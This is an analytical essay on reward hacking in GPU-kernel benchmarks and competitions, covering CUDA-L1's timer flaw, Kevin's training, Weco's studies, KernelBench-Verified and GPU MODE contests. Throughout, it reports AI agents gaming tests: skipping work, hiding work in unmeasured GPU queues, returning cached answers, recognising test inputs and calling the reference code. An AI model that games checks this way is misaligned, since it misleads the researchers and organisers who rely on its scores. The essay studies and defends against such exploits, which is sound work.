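Whether a distribution is heavy-tailed depends on the scale. The exploit scores in the worked example are lognormal, so they are heavy-tailed as speedups, but their logarithms are normal and therefore light-tailed. Taking logarithms doesn't change which kernel ranks first, so it doesn't improve the selection. It does change what "independent error" means, because an error that is added on the log scale multiplies the true speedup instead of adding to it. An exploit that skips the work replaces the kernel's true speedup with an unrelated number, so neither kind of error describes it. The theorems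 explain why tails matter, but the mixture formula describes exploits better because it assumes nothing about how error and speed combine.

Independence is a delicate assumption in any case. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero for every true value, and selection still fails. The true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one. Candidates between −1 and 1 get noisy scores, and all the others get exact ones. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with lucky noise, and no amount of selection pushes the average true value much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, since the better of the noisy candidates keep an edge, but the point survives.)

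*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more, selection still improves the goal, however they are correlated. But the paper also constructs a case with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, where large errors tend to go with poor candidates and selection drives the goal to its minimum. Exploits look more like this second case, because a kernel usually gets its most inflated score by doing the least work. The ReLU kernel, for example, is useless on any input of the test's size that contains a negative number.

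Demski and Garrabrant describe a bound on overstatement that needs no assumption about tails. If the average error over all candidates is c, and one picks at random from the top fraction f, the expected overstatement is at most c/f, because at worst all of the error is in that fraction. In the worked example, the average exploit scores about 20.5×. If the exploits are really no faster than the baseline and the genuine scores are exact, that score is overstated by 19.5, and the average overstatement over all kernels is about 0.2. The bound for the top 1% of kernels is then 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20. The actual figure is about 19, which is close to the worst case.

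### Why repeating the test does not help

More timing runs reduce noise, but an exploit produces the same false score in every run. Better timing can even raise the exploit share at the top. Suppose the spreads in the worked example are the true ones, and a single timing adds noise of 0.3. Some ordinary kernels then score above 5× by luck, and exploits make up 33% of the scores above that threshold. Averaging over many runs removes the lucky kernels but not the exploits, whose share rises to 57%. Better timing is still worthwhile because it removes lucky scores while hardly changing the number of exploits. But a high score that holds up over many runs could still come from an exploit.

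Lin and colleagues time each submission in three trials of 50 runs, with the GPU's clock speed locked and its cache cleared before each run. Even with this careful timing, they still needed separate checks for exploits, which flagged 14.5% of the submissions from their own AI agents.

Repeating the correctness check has the same weakness, because more draws from the same range only give more evidence about that range. The ReLU tests drew random numbers between 0 and 1, and the exploit would pass a thousand draws as easily as one. It failed when the researchers reversed the signs of the inputs.

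Sample splitting is a stronger remedy than repetition. Statisticians choose the best option using one part of the data and evaluate it on another, so lucky noise in the first part can't inflate the final estimate. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that the winner's curse can persist despite sample splitting. They study decisions where nobody can observe what would have happened under a different choice, so analysts fit a model to past data and use it to predict the result of each option. If the model is misspecified, meaning no setting of its parameters matches reality, it makes the same mistakes however much data it gets.

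Their simplest example has one decision, a dose between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line to a peak, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. If the peak is a benefit of 100 at a dose of 0.99, an analyst who fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited, noise-free data gets a typical error of only about 6 points over the whole range. But the line keeps rising where the true benefit collapses, so the analyst picks a dose of 1 and expects a benefit of 99.5, when the actual benefit is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves produce the same line.

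A harness can go wrong in the same way. It may be accurate for nearly every kernel but badly wrong for a small set of possible programs, and a search for the highest score tends to find those programs. A harness runs the kernel and doesn't have to predict anything, so the comparison isn't exact. But it still infers the running time of the real computation from a timer reading and a few test inputs, and that inference can be wrong in the same direction every time.

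Bastani and colleagues also tested the effect in a realistic setting. Researchers had proposed using predictive models to assign refugees to cities where they were more likely to find work, and had estimated employment gains of 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated refugees and 43 locations so that no assignment could improve the expected employment rate. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%, and a version that resampled the data many times also estimated large, stable gains. This doesn't show that the original gains were false. After the critics contacted them, one of the original teams established gains from the outcomes of refugees whose actual placement happened to match the proposed one, evidence that didn't come from the model that had chosen the placements. For a kernel, the equivalent would be a test without the original harness's flaw.

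## Does searching harder make exploits more likely to win?

If the mixture argument is right, a longer search will put more exploits among the winners, because each extra candidate is another chance to produce one. A clean test would run one model on the same tasks with the same flawed harness, vary only the number of candidates, and have someone read the winning code. The start-up DeepReinforce came closest to this test by accident, when it published results for one system before and after repairing its timer.

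### The same system before and after a repair

CUDA-L1 is a language model that DeepReinforce trained to rewrite PyTorch code so that it runs faster. In July 2025, *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) first reported an average speedup of 17.7× over the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a maximum of 449×. The ninth version of the paper, in November, reported an average of 3.12× and a maximum of 120×.

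A GPU can work through several queues of jobs at once, but KernelBench timed only one of them. A kernel that put work in another queue could therefore appear to finish early without computing any faster. Of the 250 implementations behind the July results, 82 used this flaw.

| Speedup over all 250 tasks | July 2025 | November 2025 | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 449× | 120× | 3.7 |
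| Mean | 17.7× | 3.12× | 5.7 |
| 75th percentile | 7.08× | 2.25× | 3.1 |
| Median | 1.81× | 1.42× | 1.3 |
| 25th percentile | 1.22× | 1.17× | 1.04 |

Repairing the timer sharply reduced the high scores but barely changed the low ones. If the other 168 implementations kept their scores, the repair lowered the average score of the 82 by about 44. The maximum fell by less than the mean because there was another extreme score below the false ones. This new maximum, 120×, comes from a task whose answer is always zero, so a kernel can skip the computation, which repairing the timer doesn't prevent.

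Most of the error was in Level 3, the 50 complete neural networks. The mean speedup there fell from 50.8× to 2.96× and the median from 2.66× to 1.94×. A quarter of the Level 3 tasks scored above 22.9× in July, but only one did in November. On Level 2, the mean fell only from 6.39× to 3.55×. A complete network usually takes longer to run than a short chain of operations, so a flaw that hides running time can hide more of it. The July paper had interpreted the high Level 3 scores as a sign of "particular effectiveness on complex computations".

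This happened despite careful timing. In July the team was already giving each candidate its own GPU and timing it for 30 minutes, long enough for tens of thousands of runs of a slow kernel and up to a million of a fast one. In each round, the team timed the candidate and the PyTorch version in random order, and it discarded results that varied too much. If a speedup was above 3× or more than twice the previous record, the team measured it again on another GPU of the same type and accepted the score only if the two measurements agreed to within 10%.

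These precautions were aimed at random error, which the paper calls "GPU turbulence". A quarter of the final scores were above 7×, so about 60 of the winning kernels should have triggered the second measurement, and many of them must have passed it with a false score. The team also ran the finished code on five other types of GPU. The average speedup stayed between 13.9× and 19.0×, and the maximum rose to 1,001× on the H100, so the gains appeared to replicate well. The correctness check used 1,000 random inputs where earlier work had used five, but it also missed the flaw because a kernel can exploit it and still give the right answer.

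The timer wasn't the only thing that changed between the two sets of results, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. The November paper also describes new safeguards in training, including a limit on large rewards, so the later kernels may come from a model trained under different rules. The highest Level 2 score rose from 111× to 120×, which closing a loophole can't explain. In one variant of the system, the number of tasks with a correct solution fell from 249 to 241. The team also began to count a speedup only if it exceeded 1.01×, and it added comparisons with faster ways of running PyTorch, such as torch.compile, although the figures in the table use ordinary PyTorch both times. Some of the fall from 17.7× to 3.12× may therefore reflect different kernels. They are unlikely to explain much of it, though, because a third of the original implementations used the flaw and the lower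 scores stayed where they were.

### Which methods lost the most?

DeepReinforce had tried several other methods on the same tasks, and it reported new results for them in November too. If searching harder favours exploits, the methods that search hardest should have lost the most speedup in the new results.

| Method | Mean, July | Mean, November | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, sampled directly | 0.27× | 0.23× | 1.2 |
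| DeepSeek-R1, sampled directly | 0.90× | 0.88× | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.1, evolutionary search | 1.42× | 1.18× | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, evolutionary search | 3.31× | 1.32× | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, evolutionary search | 5.16× | 1.41× | 3.7 |
| CUDA-L1, supervised tuning only | 1.20× | 1.14× | 1.05 |
| CUDA-L1, with self-training added | 4.12× | 1.36× | 3.0 |
| CUDA-L1, with ordinary reinforcement learning added | 11.4× | 2.41× | 4.7 |
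| CUDA-L1, full system | 17.7× | 3.12× | 5.7 |

Direct sampling takes the best of five attempts. In the evolutionary search, the model sees up to four earlier kernels that scored well and tries to improve on them. CUDA-L1 trains DeepSeek-V3 in stages. Supervised tuning first teaches the model to imitate 2,105 correct kernels written by other models. In self-training, the model then generates its own kernels and learns from the correct ones. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for speed. The full system also shows the model two earlier kernels with their scores. DeepReinforce used the same 250 tasks for training and testing, so the training was itself a long search for high scores on those tasks.

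The two DeepSeek-R1 rows are the most informative, because they use the same model and differ only in the search. In July, evolutionary search seemed to raise the mean speedup almost sixfold, from 0.90× to 5.16×. In November, the improvement was 60%, from 0.88× to 1.41×. So the search did find faster code, but most of the apparent gain in July was false. CUDA-L1 also shows a mix of real and false gains. The full system is still well ahead of supervised tuning alone in November (3.12× against 1.14×), but the ratio between them was more than five times as large in July.

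Llama 3.1 went through the same kind of evolutionary search as DeepSeek-R1, but its mean fell by a factor of only 1.2. A search can only multiply exploits that the model has already written, and Llama seems to have written few. It was also the weakest of the models at writing correct kernels directly, solving 68 tasks compared with DeepSeek-R1's 179.

The self-training row is harder to explain. In that stage the team kept every kernel that ran and gave correct answers, regardless of speed, so selection for high scores can't have raised the factor from 1.05 to 3.0. Perhaps the model became better at writing working code of every kind, including code that used the flaw. The number of tasks on which it beat PyTorch in July rose from 58 to 184 during this stage. Whatever the reason, a large part of the inflation in CUDA-L1 was there before anyone rewarded the model for speed.

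The factor of 1.02 for direct sampling is also odd. DeepSeek-R1's highest score fell from 62.5× to 14.4×, which alone should have lowered the mean over 250 tasks by about 0.19. The mean fell by only 0.02, so some of its other scores must have risen. OpenAI's o1 has the same pattern. If only the top score had changed, the factor for DeepSeek-R1 would have been nearly 1.3. That is still far below 3.7, so the comparison holds, but the exact factors are not very reliable.

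### How a search builds on its own exploits

The mixture argument treated the candidates as independent draws, as in best-of-N. In evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, the candidates in each round depend on scores from earlier rounds, so an exploit that scores well can win its own round and also raise the share of exploits among later candidates.

CUDA-L1 does this partly through its examples. It sorts earlier kernels into groups with similar scores and picks groups at random, with a probability proportional to

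exp((group's average score − overall average) ÷ temperature),

where the temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. At a temperature of 10, a group of kernels at 3× is only 16% more likely to supply an example than a group at 1.5×. But a group at 30× is 17 times as likely, and a group at 100× about 19,000 times. Li and colleagues say that subtracting the overall average prevents large scores from dominating. It can't, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves all of the probabilities unchanged. The rule that the two examples must come from different groups does help, since the model always sees at least one kernel from outside the top group.

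The examples seem to have had a moderate effect on the final results. With examples chosen at random, the mean fell by a factor of 4.6 between July and November, about the same as for ordinary reinforcement learning with no examples. With high scorers as examples, it fell by a factor of 5.7, or 5.6 under a different scheme for choosing them. The difference is in the expected direction, but one of this size between a few training runs could also be luck.

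Reinforcement learning has a second route, through the reward. A common method, which CUDA-L1 and *Kevin* both use, has the model write a group of answers to the same task. It then replaces each reward with the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the group's average:

normalised reward = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

Training makes answers that score above zero more likely and answers that score below zero less likely. This works well when the rewards in a group are fairly evenly spread, but a single answer with an unusual reward can dominate the update.

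Kevin reports this problem with a small, 7-billion-parameter model. The model rarely wrote a correct kernel, but it found ways to call the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace. Those answers were correct, so they earned a reward when nearly everything else earned nothing. Kevin's scoring rule gives a correct kernel 0.3 points plus its speedup, so such an answer, with a speedup of about 1, gets about 1.3. If it is the only correct answer in a group of 16, its normalised reward is 3.9. If eight of the 16 were correct with the same score, each would get only 1. Normalisation therefore rewards an answer for being rare as well as for scoring well, and when a task is too hard for the model, the rare success is likely to be an exploit.

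These exploits had speedups of about 1×, so they would never have appeared at the top of a leaderboard. They won because there were no good kernels to compete with them. This differs from the argument from tails, in which exploits win by outscoring good kernels. The developers responded by switching to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which could earn rewards without exploits. Even that model avoided part of the task on Level 2, where it rewrote the steps that needed little compute and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. The developers then gave a reward of zero to any answer that still used PyTorch's functional operators.

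An exploit with a huge score does a different kind of damage by distorting the rewards of honest kernels. Suppose 15 kernels in a group are honest, with speedups between 1× and 2×, and one exploit scores 100×. The exploit again gets a normalised reward of about 3.9, but now all the honest kernels fall below the average and get about −0.26, so training pushes the model away from them. The difference in reward between a kernel at 1× and one at 2× shrinks to 0.04, so the model learns almost nothing about how to write faster code.

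In Kevin's final training runs, the model improved each kernel over four turns. Each turn earned its own score plus 40% of the next turn's score, 16% of the one after that, and so on. This was meant to reward a slow first draft that leads to a fast kernel, but it also rewards drafts that lead to an exploit.

The limit on large rewards that DeepReinforce introduced is meant to weaken this feedback. It measures each reward in standard deviations from the mean and caps it at a fixed value. With a limit of 1.5, for example, the lone exploit in a group of 16 would get 1.5 instead of 3.9. That slows the model's drift towards the exploit but doesn't reverse it, because the exploit still has the highest reward in the group. The limit also stops working once the exploit becomes common. If five of the 16 answers use it and the rest score about the same as each other, each exploit is just under 1.5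 standard deviations above the mean, so the limit has no effect. The limit also reduces the reward for a real breakthrough as much as for a false one. Clipping is therefore useful mainly if someone uses the extra time to look for the flaw.

Feedback can still be useful. With its checks in place, Kevin achieved a mean speedup of 0.65× when it wrote 128 separate kernels for each task and the evaluation kept the fastest. When it used the same 128 attempts as 16 chains of eight turns, with results reported back after every turn, it achieved 1.10×. Feedback makes a search better at raising the score, and whether this is useful depends on whether the higher score comes from faster kernels or from exploits.

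### What happens over a hundred steps?

CUDA-L1 gives two points in time. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from the company Weco AI, followed searches as they progressed. It was written for a workshop on self-improving AI at the machine-learning conference ICLR (2026), and *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints it in full.

The researchers tested three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, on 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench. Each model ran for 100 steps on each task, and they repeated every run three times. At each step the model edited the code, saw how fast the kernel ran by itself, and built on the versions that scored well. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a complete neural network and measured whether the training ran faster. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel by itself ran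 faster than PyTorch but the training either failed to run or didn't speed up.

By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel results were reward hacking. In the plain version of the search, the rates were 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini and 84.0% for Claude. The share of tasks with a gain in the visible score exceeded the share with a gain in training by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. (The abstract describes these two numbers as the percentage of reward hacking, but the full text describes them as this difference, which would also help explain why the final figure is lower than the overall rate of 73.8%.)

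The growth from 26.4 to 57.8 is the most direct evidence that a longer search widens the gap between the score and actual performance. It is weaker evidence about exploits, because the study defines reward hacking so broadly. If an operation takes up 5% of the training time and a kernel makes it twice as fast, the whole training run becomes only 1.026 times as fast. A small overhead from fitting the kernel into the program can cancel that gain, and the study will then count the kernel as a hack even though it exploits nothing. Some kernels also fail in training because they were built only to run a finished network, which may be a serious defect but isn't a timing exploit.

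Timing noise also adds to the count, since a longer search lifts more tasks above 1× by luck. The study reports how often the two measurements disagree but doesn't break the total down by cause. Separate counts of exploits, lucky timings and real but irrelevant gains would have been much more useful here, since each could grow with search for a different reason.

The researchers also asked the models to review the search and judge whether they were exploiting the benchmark. When they asked at random after 15% of steps, the rate of hacking on kernels fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. When they asked after each new best score, it fell to 59.1%. But asking after 10% or 20% of steps brought no improvement (81.6% and 79.9%). There is no obvious reason why 15% should work when 10% and 20% don't, so the result at 15% looks like chance. On a second benchmark, a set of 10 optimisation puzzles, hacking rose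 from 44.1% to 64.8% when they asked after each new best score.

SpecBench is a later and larger study of 30 programming projects, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, and the researchers scored the results on another. Nearly every agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, so the gap between the two scores measures how far the visible score could be trusted. More search didn't close this gap and in several settings widened it, especially among the worst 10% of cases. However, the gap stayed fairly flat for one method, which repeatedly refined the best version it had found. SpecBench measures pass rates, which lack the extreme values that speedups can reach.

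In one SpecBench run, the selection step chose an exploit over a real solution. The agent, OpenAI's Codex, was asked to write a C compiler. It first wrote a real one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the search, it wrote a 2,900-line program that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The search kept this program instead of the compiler because it passed 97% of the visible tests, though it passed none of the hidden ones. A shorter search would have ended with the compiler, which was mediocre but better than the exploit.

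Weco's next study suggests the opposite. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite another's code over eight days. It proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept a rewrite only if the new agent did better on test data that the agent itself never saw. None of the selection tasks involved kernels. The researchers then gave three of the agents KernelBench tasks and again checked whether the gains carried over to training. The original agent hacked in 55% of cases, the version from step 47 in 39%, and the version from step 85 in 32%.

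So a longer search doesn't have to produce more hacking if it selects on a score that the candidates can't see and tune themselves to. Within each kernel task the agents were still optimising a visible speedup, but the search over agents had favoured those whose results held up on hidden data. It isn't clear which of the rewrites made the difference. The final agent's instructions include a reminder that its solutions will be scored on hidden data, and that alone may have had some effect. The fall from 55% to 32% is a fall from 21 of 38 cases to 12, roughly twice its standard error, and all three agents come from a single eight-day run.

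## What do the top entries turn out to be when someone examines them?

To find out what the highest-scoring kernels were doing, someone has to run them on new inputs or read their code, because a fall in average scores after a repair doesn't show this. Researchers at Meta and Stanford did both for *KernelBench-Verified*, which they released in July 2026. In May 2026, they gave the KernelBench tasks to seven language models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.6. Each model wrote five kernels per task without seeing any scores, and the researchers kept the fastest one that passed the tests.

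They made two changes to the usual scoring. One was a faster baseline that turns on TF32, a setting KernelBench left off. With TF32 on, the matrix multiplication circuits in recent NVIDIA GPUs, called Tensor Cores, can process ordinary 32-bit numbers by first rounding them to a shorter format. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, and it makes large multiplications up to eight times faster.

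The other change was a set of hidden correctness tests. KernelBench draws its test numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers ran each kernel on those inputs and on three altered copies, with every number multiplied by 3, by 0.01 or by −1. A kernel that failed on any of the four didn't count, and the model's fastest passing kernel took its place. The researchers kept the input size the same because programmers legitimately tune kernels to a particular size. Testing other sizes would also have missed the worst case, GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which gives wrong answers only at the size used in the test.

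### What were the highest scores?

The table lists only the fast kernels the paper discusses, including the ReLU kernel, so other high scores may fall between them.

| Score | Model | Task | What the kernel did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 374× | GPT-5.5 | ReLU | Returned its input unchanged |
| 235× | GPT-5.5 | Convolution whose final answer is always zero | Wrote zeros |
| 71× | GPT-5.5 | Another convolution whose final answer is always zero | Wrote zeros |
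| 34× | GPT-5.5 | Matrix multiplication whose final answer is always zero | Wrote zeros |
| Over 10× | The best model or models | Three tasks with redundant steps | Simplified the mathematics correctly |
| 8.5× | GPT-5.5 | GELU | Did all the work in one pass |
| 8.3× | Kimi K2.6 | Hinge loss | Used the wrong numbers, with almost the same result |
| 4.3× | GPT-5.5 | Cumulative product | Stopped early, which the test inputs allowed |

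Every score above 10× in the table comes from leaving work out, but only the highest is an exploit.

The three tasks always give zero for different reasons. The 71× task, like the task behind Sakana's 112×, averages numbers that an earlier step has shifted to average zero. In the 34× task, one step reduces each row to its largest number, and the next subtracts the average of that single number, which is the number itself. In the 235× task, one step turns all positive numbers into zero and the next turns all negative numbers into zero.

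Writing zeros gives the right answer for every possible input to these degenerate tasks, so it isn't an exploit. The researchers removed the three tasks before calculating any averages because no hidden test can reject this solution.

PyTorch took 4.27, 1.54 and 0.386 milliseconds on these tasks, so GPT-5.5's kernels must have taken about 18, 22 and 11 microseconds. The kernels were about equally fast, so the scores range from 34× to 235× mainly because PyTorch wasted more time on some tasks than on others.

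The researchers looked for more tasks with a constant answer by running the PyTorch version of all 250 tasks with three sets of random numbers in each of the four input ranges. Only these three tasks gave the same answer every time. The softmax task that once produced a 124× score isn't among them, perhaps because the benchmark has changed since. METR used stricter quality filters in February 2025, which removed 45 of the 270 tasks in the original release.

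The three tasks with redundant steps are harder to classify. One of them averages an image down to a single point and then averages that point again. The output still depends on the input, so the researchers kept these tasks in the benchmark. A speedup above 10× on these tasks is real, but it is measured against a weak baseline.

### Why did the average fall?

GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models, but its average speedup fell from 1.43× under the old scoring to 0.88× under the new. It still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks. The other six models averaged between 0.47× and 0.80×. Each average is a geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n speedups.

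Most of the drop in GPT-5.5's average speedup came from the new baseline. On Level 2, where matrix multiplications and convolutions take most of the running time, the new baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85×. The hidden tests had a larger effect on Level 1, where they lowered the average from 1.37× to 1.17× before the new baseline lowered it to 0.90×.

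The baseline was the first place to look for why the average speedup was too high, which complicates the case against exploits. But a slow baseline distorts scores differently from an exploit. TF32 makes a multiplication at most about eight times faster, so leaving it off in the baseline can inflate a score by no more than that, though it inflates scores on many tasks. On 59 of the 250 tasks, the new baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more.

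The hidden tests rejected previously accepted kernels on 35 tasks, 26 of them on Level 1. Some of these kernels had only numerical faults, such as a variance formula that loses accuracy when the inputs are very large or very small. But the tests also removed the 374× score. Changing the baseline could not have done that, because ReLU involves no multiplication for TF32 to speed up. Replacing one score of 374× with 1× among 100 tasks lowers the geometric mean by about 6%, so that kernel probably accounts for more than a third of the hidden tests' effect on GPT-5.5's Level 1 average.

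The new baseline may be somewhat unfair to the models. One Level 2 task is a matrix multiplication followed by four short steps, which GPT-5.5 merged into one. The kernel scored 0.21×, which the paper attributes to the multiplication taking so long that merging the other steps hardly helps. But the paper also estimates that PyTorch needs 0.8 milliseconds for the multiplication and 0.15 for the rest, so the small gain from merging can hardly explain a kernel that is almost five times slower. More likely, the kernel did its multiplication without TF32. The paper acknowledges that its baseline penalises kernels that leave multiplication to NVIDIA's standard library. The 0.88× therefore partly measures whether the kernels had TF32 turned on, as the baseline did.

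The researchers also tested the models with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× on Level 2 and 1.12× on Level 3 in these tests, with the hidden tests still in place. So it can write kernels that are faster than a well-configured baseline, and its low average for 32-bit numbers doesn't mean that its gains were generally false.

The error tolerance also affects the measured speedup. The main results allow errors of up to 0.001. With KernelBench's stricter limit of 0.0001, GPT-5.5's Level 1 average rises from 0.90× to 1.25×, because the stricter check disqualifies many slow kernels whose rounding errors are slightly above the limit. The paper's finding that no model beats PyTorch on average at any level therefore depends on the looser limit. The looser limit is reasonable because correct kernels often add numbers in a different order from PyTorch,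 and with millions of numbers the rounding errors can exceed 0.0001.

### What was left after the hidden tests?

Tests on four input ranges can't catch everything, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the code of 453 kernels that had passed the tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged 6 kernels as suspicious, Claude alone flagged another 8, GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, and neither flagged the remaining 405.

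The paper gives the number of remaining hacks as four (0.9%) in one place and six (1.3%) in another. Four is the better count, because when the researchers read the six kernels, they found that two had only hard-coded a loop's length to match the task size, which is normal practice and gives correct answers at that size.

Even so, four is probably an undercount of the incorrect kernels. Only Claude flagged another eight, which the paper describes as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. Counting those would raise the total to 12, or 2.6%.

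It is also unclear which kernels the audit covered. According to the appendix, the 453 kernels came from five models, but the study tested seven. Going by the success rates in the main results, all seven models together produced about 770 kernels faster than PyTorch, and any five of them produced more than 500. The researchers may have audited an earlier or smaller set.

The four hacks scored 8.3×, 4.3×, 1.1× and 1.02×, and they don't all look deliberate. I would call the 8.3× kernel, from Kimi K2.6, a bug that the test couldn't detect. It calculates the hinge loss, a measure of prediction error, averaged over about a billion predictions. It compares most predictions with the wrong target, but on random data the average comes out almost the same. By a rough count, PyTorch passes over the data seven times and this kernel only once, so a corrected version would probably be nearly as fast.

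GPT-5.5's 4.3× kernel multiplies the numbers in a long row one after another and records each running product. The test numbers are below 1, so the product soon becomes too small for the GPU to represent and rounds to zero. The kernel then stops and leaves the rest of the row as zeros. The answers are correct for all finite inputs, because zero times any finite number is zero, so Claude was wrong to judge that larger numbers would produce wrong answers. But the speed depends on the test data. If the products didn't shrink to zero, the kernel would have to work through the whole row. The hidden tests couldn't reveal this, because the harness used the altered inputs only to check answers and always timed kernels on the original ones.

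The other two hacks gained very little. Gemini 3 Flash replaced a final scaling step with a constant that is usually right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 started a network from zeros where the original starts from random numbers. When the researchers removed the test inputs from the prompt and asked for new kernels for these four tasks, the faults didn't return. With only four tasks, though, some faults might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway.

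### How did a slow solver take first place?

Competitions give entrants a direct reason to care about first place, whereas KernelBench offers no reward for the fastest kernel on a task. *KernelBot* describes the platform behind a series of public competitions run by GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers. Entrants submit kernels as often as they like, and the organisers publish all the code when a competition ends.

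In one of these competitions, in July 2026, entrants wrote code to compute eigendecompositions quickly on NVIDIA's B200 GPU. An eigendecomposition finds the directions in which a matrix only stretches or shrinks things (its eigenvectors) and how much it does so in each direction (its eigenvalues). The leaderboard ranked entries by the geometric mean of their times on 13 sets of matrices. The first-place entry scored 1.203 milliseconds, and the runner-up scored 7.100.

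The explanation comes from the AI agent that wrote the entry for its owner. According to Twinkle, in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, the program kept the answers it had computed during an untimed check and returned them when the clock was running. The answers were correct and the timer worked, but no eigendecomposition took place while it ran. The remaining 1.2 milliseconds went mostly on recognising the matrices. (Twinkle puts the lead over second place at "about seven times", but the two times give 5.9.)

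The same owner's accepted entry, which computes its answers, ranked 27th on 13 July at 39.976 milliseconds. The leader at that point took 6.598 milliseconds, about a sixth as long. If the entries ranked above the owner's were legitimate, the competition distinguished fast solvers from slow ones quite well. Returning stored answers was about 33 times faster than computing them, which moved the owner from well down the table to the top without making the solver any faster.

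Twinkle had worked on honest improvements for days before storing the answers. One large improvement was a special method for a set of matrices whose eigenvalues are nearly all close to 1 or −1. It took about 8.4 milliseconds, while a general solver takes over 100. Another improvement, to a different set, changed the overall mean by less than 1%. The best honest version that passed all the tests took 29.9 milliseconds, and storing the answers improved on that 25-fold. An optimiser guided only by the score would have had no reason to return to honest improvements.

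Twinkle argues that whether this counts as cheating depends on the purpose. A service that often receives the same matrix should store the answer, and 1.2 milliseconds would then be an accurate time for a repeated request. But as far as anyone knows, the other entrants were timed on new calculations, so the comparison with them was meaningless. I think that's right, because the leaderboard was supposed to rank eigensolvers, and a lookup is useless for a matrix the program hasn't seen.

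### An exploit worth only a factor of two

GPU MODE hosted a contest in grouped matrix multiplication, where one call performs several separate multiplications. It ran from 17 January to 13 February 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell NVFP4 Hackathon Terms and Conditions*. The harness timed 15 calls together and divided the total by 15. One entry, written by an AI agent, did the work for all 15 calls in a single kernel launch.

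In a post dated 9 March, GPU MODE (2026) compared the entry's recorded times with the times for separate calls:

| Test case | Separate calls | Recorded time per call | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.07 µs | Exploit not used | None |
| 2 | 39.23 µs | 23.07 µs | 1.70× |
| 3 | 21.34 µs | 8.47 µs | 2.52× |
| 4 | 18.75 µs | 4.83 µs | 3.88× |

The entry still did all of the multiplication while the clock was running. It saved only the fixed time needed to start a kernel, by doing so once instead of 15 times. GPU MODE measured this startup time at about 19.5 microseconds. Startup makes up most of the running time on small tasks, so the exploit helped most there. It would have gained only 8% on the largest case, so the entry's code turned it off for that case.

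nataliakokoromyti, who proposed a repair in *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*, describes the effect very differently, writing that the exploit makes the reported time per call about a fifteenth of the real time. That would be true if the one working call took no longer than usual, but it had 15 times as much work to do, and in case 2 it took almost nine times as long as a normal call.

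The geometric mean of the false gains across the four cases is about 2×, which could easily decide a close contest but wouldn't look impossible on the leaderboard. The organisers were still discussing how to repair the harness on 22 February, nine days after the contest closed. The eigensolver entry claimed a much larger gain because it skipped nearly all of the work, and its almost sixfold lead was easy to notice.

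### How common are exploits in live competitions?

Screening every submission gives some idea of how often entrants use exploits, which individual cases can't show. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) reports on three KernelBot competitions for AMD GPUs. The competitions received 182,798 submissions over 32 days. KernelGuard is a screening system that combines fixed rules, a check against physical limits and a language model that looks for cheating. Before the organisers introduced it, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks. Afterwards, 152 of 40,998 were (0.37%).

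The fall is large, but KernelGuard may not have caused all of it. The two periods cover different stages of the competitions, and entrants who expected to be caught may have stopped submitting exploits. The counts include only the exploits that someone recognised. The 4,889 hacked submissions could have come from fairly few entrants, since one person or agent can submit the same trick hundreds of times.

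Still, 3.45% is useful for the mixture argument, which depends on the overall share of exploits. The earlier worked example assumed a share of 1%, which made exploits 57% of the scores above 5×. With the same invented spreads, that figure would be 82% at a share of 3.45% and 33% at a share of 0.37%. Even at 0.37%, exploits would still make up about 98% of the scores above 10×. In practice, KernelGuard should leave fewer exploits at the top than this suggests, because Baslak and colleagues also reject physically impossible scores, which are the highest ones. Their published rates cover all submissions, so they don't show how many of the leading entries were hacked.

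The share also varies a lot between settings. The 14.5% that Lin and colleagues found among their own agents' submissions is about four times the rate in the AMD competitions before KernelGuard, where some entrants were human. The two teams also used different checks, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is real.

### Which entries does anyone examine?

The well-known cases all had astonishing scores. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), a company's account of its own mistake, is typical. Its agent wrote a kernel for AMD GPUs that combined three steps of a neural network and scored 104.89× over PyTorch. The kernel was reading garbage from memory, but it passed every check until the company added one that tested whether a kernel gives the same answer twice. A kernel with the same fault and a score of 1.3× might never have been written about.

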